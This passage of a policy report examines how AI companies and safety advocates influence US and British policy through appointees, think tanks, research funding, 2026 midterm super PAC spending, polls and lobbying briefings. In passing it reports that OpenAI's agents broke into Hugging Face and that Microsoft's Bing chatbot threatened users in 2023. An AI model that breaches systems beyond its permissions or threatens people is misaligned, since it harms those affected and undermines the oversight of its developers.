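| Michael Kratsios | Executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers | Director of the White House science office |
| Emil Michael | Executive at Uber | Under secretary of defense for research and engineering |

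Michael has more direct power than a fellow, whose memos a senator can ignore, because he runs much of the Pentagon's research. Stretton's objection also applies at least as strongly here. The White House gave Sacks conflict-of-interest waivers so that he could work on AI while keeping some technology investments, whereas a fellow paid by a foundation does not usually profit if a bill passes.

These careers don't prove that the appointees' old firms changed any decision either. Trump chose people who already agreed with him about regulation, and he might have followed the same policy with other advisers. To show that Sacks or Krishnan made a difference, a researcher would need to find a decision that the White House changed after one of them argued for the change.

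People also move from government to industry campaigns. Taylor Budowich, a former White House aide, runs the Innovation Council, which backs Trump's AI agenda. Sacks endorsed it soon after stepping down, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces another network to former employees of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that had worked on the cryptocurrency industry's campaign in Washington. The network includes nonprofits, advertising campaigns and super PACs, with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

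Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the congressional commission that warned in 2021 that America was unprepared for AI. In 2022 Politico reported that his charity had indirectly paid the salaries of officials in President Biden's science office, much as Open Philanthropy later paid for fellows in Congress. Fortune (2025) describes a June AI Expo in Washington that presented his view that AI, business, geopolitics and defence belong together. Companies there could meet officials who might buy their products, and the officials heard about the race with China.

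Trade coalitions work with whichever party is in power. Two days after the November 2026 elections, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that the coalition hoped for more attention to consumer protection and to access to technology's benefits once Democrats took the majority. "Safety standards" can mean anything from a voluntary checklist to compulsory tests, so the call doesn't show that the coalition favors caution. The draft text it supports will be better evidence of its position.

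The two networks also overlap at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Dean Ball, a former senior AI adviser in the White House science office, is a senior fellow there, according to The Federalist Society's *Dean W. Ball* (2025). Binghamton University lists the think tank among past hosts of Horizon fellows.

Company gifts to think tanks are harder to trace than foundation grants. American private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, but companies need not disclose money they give directly to think tanks. The caution side may therefore look better funded than its opponents only because its funding is better documented. Foundation funding can also be hard to trace. Horizon, for example, has received millions from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy donors without always naming them.

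### Which research each party reads

Funding a report does not ensure that legislators will use it. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (2026) identifies think tanks as a dominant supplier of expertise to government. It examines 81,163 policy documents, including think-tank reports, that government bodies had cited. A think-tank report can bring academic research to a committee that would not read the original paper, but only about 40 per cent of these documents cited any scientific publications.

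Congressional committees cite more left-leaning think tanks when Democrats run them and more right-leaning ones when Republicans do, especially in the House. Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang found a similar division in citations of scientific papers (*Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, 2025). Only 5 per cent of the scientific papers that congressional committees and think tanks cited were cited by both party camps.

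The figure may overstate how much party affects which papers committees cite. There are millions of scientific papers, and the parties hold hearings on different subjects, so even committees that chose papers impartially would often pick different ones. The best comparison is with how often two committees run by the same party cite the same paper. The study also covers policy in general, and AI divides the parties less clearly than many subjects do.

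Still, the finding may help explain why academics struggle to be heard, because a good paper on AI is likely to reach only one party, perhaps only through a think tank that the other party distrusts. Donors who want lasting influence therefore have reason to fund think tanks on both sides, and Horizon's placements fit that strategy. The party in power also hires most committee staff, as Irwin notes, so in January 2027 House Democrats will choose many of the people who write briefings on AI. If the pattern holds, those briefings will cite more left-leaning think tanks even if the research has not changed.

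Some fellowships try to connect research with legislation by helping experts write proposals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) introduces fellows working on questions such as how government should evaluate AI models before using them. If Kingdon was right that a solution has to be ready before a policy window opens, funding such proposals may be a better use of money than funding another report about the danger of AI.

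### Who pays for AI research

Technology companies pay for much of the research that both parties might read. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that researchers' ties to industry bias what policymakers know. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, in which most of the academic computer scientists sampled had at some point worked for or received money from big technology companies.

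A count of researchers who received company money "at some point" would include those who had only a small award ten years ago. Some of the companies' sharpest critics are former employees. A stronger test of whether funding affects researchers' views would compare what those with and without company money conclude about the same policy, after allowing for their field and earlier views.

In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that policies involving a heavy commitment should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had founded AI companies. The article was later updated to note that several contributors had unlisted affiliations, without specifying which. The argument may still be right,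 but legislators should know about such ties when they consider it.

Advocates of caution pay for research too, and that money may soon depend on AI companies. Redwood Research, a safety group with a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Only some of that would go to AI safety, but the people who investigate these companies would then have a financial reason to hope that the companies' share prices stay high.

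### Whether to wait for more evidence

The dispute over who funds research matters partly because many policymakers say they are waiting for the results of that research. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he said that AI rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Jacob Helberg, whom Trump later appointed to the State Department, raised a similar objection to rules on discrimination, so critics who focus on AI's present harms also face demands for evidence.

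Casper and colleagues reply that waiting can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Subtle harms are hard to measure. The worst accidents may also have no precedent; the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

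They also compare recent statements about AI with older ones by opponents of rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. For example, they quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that a request for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it does not show that this is true of the statements about AI. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and it is hard to see how anyone could get it in advance.

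The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one of the strongest arguments for waiting for evidence before regulating AI. They say that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe cannot be checked against past data, so governments should not base costly restrictions on them. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz says new rules should wait until researchers know what dangers AI poses beyond those of existing computer systems. On this view, a mistaken rule can also do harm by keeping useful products from people for years.

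Casper and colleagues accept part of this. They separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they work, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban on some use of AI, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty sooner, because the reports would reduce the uncertainty. They list 15 measures of the second kind. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while Britain and the United States had adopted only one, a government institute to study AI.

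Opponents worry that such duties will burden developers and lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that if reports persuade legislators to go further, that is how evidence-based policy should work. This answer is convincing for large developers, but Casper and colleagues are too quick to treat the extra paperwork as negligible, since a poorly chosen threshold could impose it on small developers.

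The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest, because *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* also called for incident reporting. At the end of June 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require it. His AI Incident Reporting Act would make leading developers report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. About a month later OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face. Irwin writes that Moran's was the only bill that would have forced the company to disclose it. People who want evidence before regulation have good reason to support such a bill, and those who oppose it should explain how else they expect to get the evidence.

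## Election spending and the 2026 US midterms

A senator can ignore a policy fellow's memo more easily than a group with several million dollars to spend on the next election. Super PACs can influence legislators by helping to elect people who already agree with their donors, or by spending against one opponent to deter others.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the AI industry's strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake built up a huge fund, used it against candidates who wanted rules its donors disliked, and supported allies and possible allies in both parties. The threat of such spending also reaches party leaders. According to The Nation, they can't miss the industry's preferences when they are trying to protect their members.

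Deterrence should work best on the first few legislators to take up an issue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network can afford to attack four legislators in one election, and that each attack lowers the target's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A lone sponsor of an AI bill can expect the full 20-point loss. If 40 legislators sponsor the bill, each has a one-in-ten chance of being a target, so the expected loss for each is 2 points.

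Spending records may understate the influence of money, because unspent money can also deter legislators, and a legislator who quietly drops an idea for a bill leaves no record. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing retiring legislators, who have no election to fear, with those running again. If the threat works, retiring legislators should have become more willing to sponsor AI rules, relative to the others, after the first large AI election-spending network began in August 2025.

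### Who paid for the campaigns

That network, Leading the Future, started with about $100 million in backing. Public First followed a few months later to oppose it. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, wanted to make AI itself a campaign issue. The table draws mainly on Gage's guide.

| Network | Main donors | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation, and one federal law that preempts state laws |
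| Public First | Dario Amodei ($1 million), other Anthropic staff; Anthropic gave $40 million to a linked nonprofit | Binding rules for the most advanced developers, with support from both parties |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees, teachers' and professors' unions | To make AI money "politically toxic" |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | To make Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry |

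Leading the Future and Public First each have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Leading the Future's are Think Big (Democratic) and American Mission (Republican), and Public First's are Jobs and Democracy (Democratic) and Defending Our Values (Republican). Few voters would guess from these names that the groups' ads were connected to AI.

According to Sledge, Anthropic gave to the nonprofit Public First Action on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The gift may still have helped the super PACs indirectly, by covering costs that other donors would otherwise have had to meet. Professors also donated through their union, the American Association of University Professors. Academics who had struggled to get limits on companies into federal policy thus played a small part in a campaign to defeat the companies' allies.

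### Why the totals differ

Published totals for AI election money range from under $50 million to more than $200 million. They differ mostly because some count money raised while others count money spent, and because they were compiled on different dates.

| Total | What it counts | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $44 million | Spending by the two biggest networks on 40 candidates | End of June |
| $72.3 million | Spending for or against candidates by AI-focused super PACs | 6 November |
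| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats | 5 November |
| $107 million | Money that AI-focused PACs had raised | August |
| Over $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised | April |
| Over $200 million | Money that the groups said they had raised | July |

The first and last figures come from CNBC (2026), and the April figure comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

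Gage takes the $72.3 million figure from a tracker run by the publication Transformer. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the data come from filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), including reports of independent expenditures. These are payments for messages that urge voters to elect or defeat a candidate and are planned without the candidate's help. Salaries and general advertising about AI don't count.

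The $79 million figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a project of the writer Molly White. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported it at almost the same time. Both trackers count spending, so the $6.7 million gap probably reflects which groups each one classes as AI groups. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that supports the AI industry, spent about $2 million on three Senate races, so including or omitting it would account for nearly a third of the gap.

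AI PACs had raised close to $110 million by August. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that they had spent only $55.5 million of it by then. The $110 million is not comparable with the figures of $72.3 million and $79 million, which are for spending rather than fundraising.

Further filings, covering 15 October to 23 November, came out on 3 December, after both November totals. They should not change those totals much, because super PACs must report large payments for or against a candidate within a day during the last weeks of a campaign. The filings are more useful for identifying late donors, though Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026) quotes a New York Times article saying that some donors remain hidden. Spending can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's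 findings, says the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

By Transformer's count, groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million and the industry's network spent $27.9 million. But the pro-regulation groups put about a third of their money into one race, which they lost, and on the industry side, Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. In lobbying, by contrast, companies spend far more than their critics.

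Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), so AI super PACs accounted for only about 2 per cent of that spending. Elon Musk, who has his own AI company, contributed more than $400 million. The trackers evidently don't count his contributions as AI money, and the AI total would be several times larger if they did.

### The fight over Alex Bores

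The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's measure on advanced AI, which made him the kind of politician a network following Fairshake's model would want to punish.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million. That was 42 per cent of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

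Leading the Future defeated Bores, the candidate it attacked, but the district is still likely to have a representative who wants AI rules. Public First spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future and lost. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, the technology industry coalition, told Fortune (2026) that Bores's supporters had wanted to be able to say they had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion".

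Nobody can tell from one primary whether the attack ads beat Bores. He might have lost without them, or lost by more without Public First's help. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could conclude from the race that the industry will spend millions to defeat sponsors, or that somebody will spend even more to defend them.

The attack also gave AI far more publicity than Leading the Future can have wanted. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If Schattschneider was right that the stronger side should keep a conflict private, spending $8 million to attack an assemblyman was counterproductive.

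In March, the AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost (Brown 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*). By October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What happened in November

Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November. The table lists each network's notable results from Gage's guide, which she updated when a few races were still undecided.

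| Network | Results it wanted | Results it didn't want |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) won in Florida, along with candidates in safe seats | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout (all R) lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener (all D) won, as did Pete Ricketts (R) | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer (all R) lost |
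| Guardrails Alliance | Jon Husted, Aaron Flint, Jay Feely and Laurie Buckhout (all R) and Jimmy Gomez (D) lost | None |
| Tomorrow Together | Jon Husted, Roger Marshall, Juan Ciscomani, Tom Barrett, Derrick Van Orden and Rob Bresnahan (all R) lost | None |

The last two groups seem to have the most impressive record, which Gage puts at 11 for 11. Husted appears on both lists, so they defeated ten people, nine of them Republicans. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

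On the morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. They won in South Carolina and Texas, and in Kansas, where they had last won a Senate race in 1932, according to Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. If every vulnerable Republican had a 90 per cent chance of losing, independently of the others, a group that picked nine of them at random would have a 39 per cent chance (0.9⁹) of picking only losers. The real chance would be higher, because candidates of the same party tend to lose together in a wave election.

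The table allows a rough comparison of party and AI policy as predictors of who won. Predicting that every Democrat wins and every Republican loses is correct for 19 of the 21 politicians named, all except Ricketts and Gomez. Predicting that the candidate favoured by the pro-regulation groups wins is correct for 16. Four of the five exceptions are Republicans whom Public First supported.

The fifth is Moskowitz, whose race in Florida is especially informative because the two big networks backed opposing candidates. Leading the Future supported Moskowitz, a Democrat, who beat Singer, the Republican supported by Public First. Public First used the same AI policy to choose candidates in both parties, yet all four Democrats in the table won and only one of the five Republicans did. Party evidently mattered much more than AI money. Gomez's defeat is the only one of Guardrails Alliance's successes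 that the wave can't explain, and a single race in Los Angeles is weak evidence.

### Safe seats and silent ads

Networks can improve their win record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, much of it in safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and suggested that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

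Supporting a candidate who is sure to win still makes sense if the aim is access. The new representative will know who helped, and may take that donor's call sooner than one from an academic with a good paper. So a victory in a safe seat is weak evidence of voters' views, but it might still matter in Congress. Researchers could check meeting records and votes to see whether these winners treat the industry better than similar legislators it did not support.

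Most of the ads weren't about AI, so they didn't test either narrative on voters. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported that Leading the Future and Public First had largely avoided the subject in their television and digital advertising. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online ad campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised a Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, while in Texas another ad called a Republican a "MAGA warrior".

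The South Carolina Senate race was an exception in that the industry's money became an issue there. Darline Graham had filled her late brother Lindsey's seat in July and said in a debate that the country needed to build data centres. Leading the Future's super PACs then spent $4.8 million supporting her, according to press reports, although Gage found only $3.2 million in FEC records. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", and a separate group ran an ad saying that data centres were paying for Graham's campaign. A poll published on 28 October showed the candidates tied at 48 per cent, and Andrews won the election.

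Graham's defeat is consistent with Guardrails Alliance's argument that candidates lose votes by taking AI money. But Democrats also won in states where data centres were less prominent, and nobody knows how Graham would have done without the donation. She may have received the money because she was already at risk of losing.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) looked for a broader pattern in the results using its AI Policy Scorecard, which rates members of Congress from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster) based on their votes and public statements. Of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election, 13 were boosters, as were two of the five defeated Republican senators.

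These figures should be compared with those for the Republicans who kept their seats. Republicans average 3.64 on the scorecard for data centres and Democrats 1.97, so in a year when Republicans lose, most of the losers will be boosters whether or not voters care about AI. The parties were close on the other four subjects that Newsweek scored, which include safety and regulation. If boosters lost more often than sceptical Republicans in equally competitive seats, that would be evidence that voters penalised them for their views.

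Husted's case is also evidence against seeing the spending as a simple penalty. He had welcomed data centres to Ohio but later sponsored a bill to stop them from raising other customers' electricity bills. By the end of October he had a middling score of 3.2 and was still the sceptics' largest target, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). A group that wants legislators to change their behaviour has to stop attacking those who do, because otherwise legislators gain nothing by changing.

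Whether super PACs deter legislators may depend more on what legislators believe about the results than on what caused them. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less now, and they could do so even if the wave, rather than AI, beat the industry's candidates. But a Democrat in a safe seat has more to fear from a primary, where a wave offers no protection, and the attack on Bores came in a primary. Leading the Future still has money and says it is preparing for 2028.

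### Two polls, 56 per cent and 1 per cent

Pollsters produced very different figures for how much AI mattered to voters.

| Poll | Question | Share naming AI or data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor were they in your vote? | 56% said crucial or major |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | What is the most important problem facing the country? | 3% |
| NBC, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% |
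| New York Times/Siena, October | What is the most important issue in deciding your vote? | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% |

The table paraphrases the questions. Cygnal is a Republican polling firm, and its founder, Brent Buchanan, described its result in Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

The exit poll asked people to rate AI and data centres, so they could call the issue a major factor without ranking it above others. The other polls allowed only one answer. A voter who blames a new data centre for doubling their electricity bill could truthfully call data centres a major factor in the exit poll and choose the cost of living in Cygnal's. If 56% of voters were like this and only 1% put AI above everything else, both polls would be accurate.

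A poll question that names a subject also brings it to mind. In the New York Times/Siena poll, people instead answered in their own words, and AI did worst of all.

The 56 per cent figure is hard to interpret without ratings for other issues. If 85 per cent called prices a major factor, AI would look secondary. The figure also doesn't show how many people changed their vote, because a lifelong Democrat can call AI a major factor and vote as usual. It may also include voters who wanted more data centres.

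Polls that make respondents choose between issues come closer to measuring what Culpepper means by salience. By that measure AI was still a minor issue in November 2026, so under his theory companies would still be able to win on details that few voters follow. But Cygnal also asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician could therefore safely act against the AI industry, even though few voters considered this their top priority.

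An issue can also affect an election when only a small number of people care strongly about it. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares AI with gun safety and abortion, which are seldom most voters' main concern but each decide some people's votes on their own. It also reports that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races. Campaigns don't usually spend money on subjects they think voters ignore, so the committee probably thought voters cared about these.

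Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centres, according to Newsweek, about twice what all the AI super PACs spent on candidates. Voters therefore heard much more about data centres from ordinary party campaigning than from either AI network.

It is unclear whether those ads worked. Reason, a libertarian magazine, noted that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests this was because Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left less to argue about. Or Democrats may have run the ads in harder districts, where they would have done worse with any message. A campaign could test the ads by running them in randomly chosen parts of a district and comparing the results.

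### Data centres and the caution narrative

Local votes on data centres had much clearer results. Across ten states, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 ballot measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

The Democratic wave doesn't explain this well, because Democrats and Republicans in these places voted much alike, according to Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor. A measure is more likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so these places aren't typical. But Gallup found that seven in ten Americans would oppose a data centre in their own area.

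People objected to data centres because of higher electricity bills, heavy water use and damage to the environment. In Buchanan's focus groups they described them as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works", and some feared surveillance. None of these objections depends on AI escaping human control, and the one about electricity applies however cautious the developer is, so most of this opposition is not support for the caution narrative. The worries about surveillance and corporate power are closer to those of present-harm critics.

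There is some overlap. Persily thinks wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and warnings from AI executives about lost jobs and other risks had added to that anxiety. A Montana campaign ran an ad in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of human extinction. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat after proposing a ban on superintelligence, although he tied AI mainly to jobs and the cost of living.

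Opponents of data centres could also slow AI development without meaning to. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans might affect about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. Advocates of caution might welcome the delay, but blocking a data centre doesn't require anyone to test a model, and the developer may build elsewhere.

The alliance may also be easy to break. A company that builds its own power station and cuts local electricity bills would answer the most common objection and could still train the same model. A pollster could ask people who voted against a data centre whether they would accept it on those terms. Those who said yes would be voters whom advocates of caution had never persuaded.

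## What policymakers and campaigners report: interviews, surveys and briefings

To learn what a legislator thought after a private meeting with a lobbyist or campaigner, researchers can ask the people who were there. Their accounts provide information that election results can't, and cover dinners and conversations that lobbying registers miss. But people misremember, may not know what changed their minds, and often have a reason to exaggerate their own influence.

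### Seventeen experts on how companies influence policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, reports on 17 interviews with AI policy experts that Kevin Wei conducted in January and February 2024. Wei showed the experts a list of channels through which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts named each channel.

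| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby in meetings, at dinners and at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or promote sympathetic ones | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold or select facts about their systems | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to executives' fame or expertise | 7 |
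| Media capture | Sponsor content or cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give campaign money or invitations to speak | 4 |
| Information overload | Send more material than officials can assess | 1 |

One way to set the agenda is to move an argument into technical detail. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing about military strategy with generals who have all the statistics. The staffer also thought offices with more technical staff were less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. If so, donor-funded fellows may sometimes moderate the bills their funders want.

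Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors, the behavior Stigler's theory would predict. One of them said such barriers were irrelevant when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most did not think companies had already captured US policy.

Wei and colleagues found the experts through employers, published lists of AI specialists, web searches and referrals from people they knew. They invited people with varied politics and backgrounds but nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Ten of the interviews were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, five with academics and other researchers, and only two with people who had worked in Congress. The study is therefore mostly evidence of what informed outsiders believe about policymakers.

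The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, which may differ from how often companies use it or how well it works. Showing people a list also reminds them of channels they might not have mentioned otherwise. The low figure for information overload is more convincing because it agrees with the study of public comments, which found no sign that companies were overwhelming regulators with evidence. The figure for donations is out of date because the interviews took place about 18 months before the first large AI election-spending network began.

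*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes AI companies' influence as a threat to the rule of law. Wei and colleagues think it is too early to say that companies have captured a policy while legislators are still debating it. Judging capture also requires deciding which outcomes harm the public. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study would probably disagree about that, since they named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

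### What officials tell pollsters

Surveys can cover many more officials than interviews, but in less detail. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Officials who thought government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
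| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

ChatGPT probably explains part of the rise, although Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other events. Democrats and Republicans expected similar harms and benefits from AI but differed more over policy. Persuading a Republican official that AI is dangerous may therefore not be enough to win support for a particular law. Only 30 per cent of officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

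In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (January 2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff examine how AI becomes a partisan issue. In December 2021 they invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey, and 129 offices (less than 2 per cent) in 44 states replied. About 84 respondents were Republicans and 43 were Democrats. In a group of only 43, chance alone can shift a percentage by up to about 15 points, so small differences between the parties mean little.

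Among Democrats, 51 per cent thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. But 73 per cent of all respondents considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, with little difference between the parties.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how three states passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022. They identify four things that can trigger a partisan fight: how advocates define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the bill seems to belong to.

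| Law | What the debate centred on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho 2019, tools that assess defendants before trial | Racial bias at first, then transparency | Unanimous |
| Illinois 2019, AI analysis of job interviews | Telling applicants and getting their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, amendment to the hiring law | Reporting applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed it |
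| Colorado 2021, insurance pricing | Discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Several social and ethical risks | Support from both parties |

In Idaho, the bill's Republican sponsor won over opponents by dropping a requirement that the tools be free of bias while keeping public access to the documents behind them. The bail insurance industry had helped draft the bill because the tools threatened its business. Present-harm critics can learn from this that some industries may be allies, and that a transparency bill may pass easily but leave out the protection against bias that they wanted most.

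The two Colorado laws also offer some evidence on whether academics can influence legislators. In 2021 no academic testified on the insurance bill, twelve civil-rights and consumer groups supported it, and Republicans opposed it. A year later six academics testified for limits on facial recognition, and some Republicans voted for the limits. Jacobson and colleagues think that academics may have helped, and in their survey both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's ethical and social effects. But ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 bill or asked for big changes to it, while the 2022 law mostly affected police and schools, so the academics' testimony may not explain the Republican votes. The researchers also studied only bills that passed, which excludes any that died in a partisan fight.

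Surveys from 2026 suggest that members of Congress and their staff now want more regulation of AI, although the publishers give few details about the surveys. Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) reports that federal policymakers and senior staff named AI far more often than any other area as most in need of further federal regulation. In February, the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reported that 57 per cent of congressional aides in a separate survey wanted a mix of federal and state AI rules. Aides from both parties gave almost identical answers, according to HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*.

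Members' public positions are much more partisan. A NOTUS reporter who compiled their statements and bills found that their views on AI now largely follow party lines. Aides may be freer to disagree with their party in a survey than their bosses are in public. The survey also offered them a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules, which is hard to object to.

Some policymakers now get advice from AI models. In *AI use surges among policymakers*, Hawkins (2026) reports that 27 per cent of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff said AI informed their views on a topic, up from 17 per cent in 2025. That put AI about level with experts and web searches. An aide who asks a chatbot for arguments about an AI bill is using a product whose developer the bill may regulate.

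### How ControlAI briefs British politicians

In a 2023 poll of more than 100 British MPs, 23 per cent felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society (Appraise, *MP survey 2023*, 2023). Only 6 per cent thought existing regulators had the skills to regulate it (Carter, *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI*).

ControlAI, a campaign group that also pays for videos about AI risk, set out to meet as many parliamentarians as possible, although its staff had no contacts in Parliament. They planned to tell each one that superintelligence could cause human extinction and ask them to take a public position. Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, described the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) and updated it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026).

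García Martínez first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI, but this was slow. Emailing strangers worked better than expected, as long as the staff kept following up. At the end of each meeting, García Martínez tries to ask which colleague might be interested and, if necessary, asks for an introduction. Of 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026, 126 were with parliamentarians and 14 with only their staff. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent.

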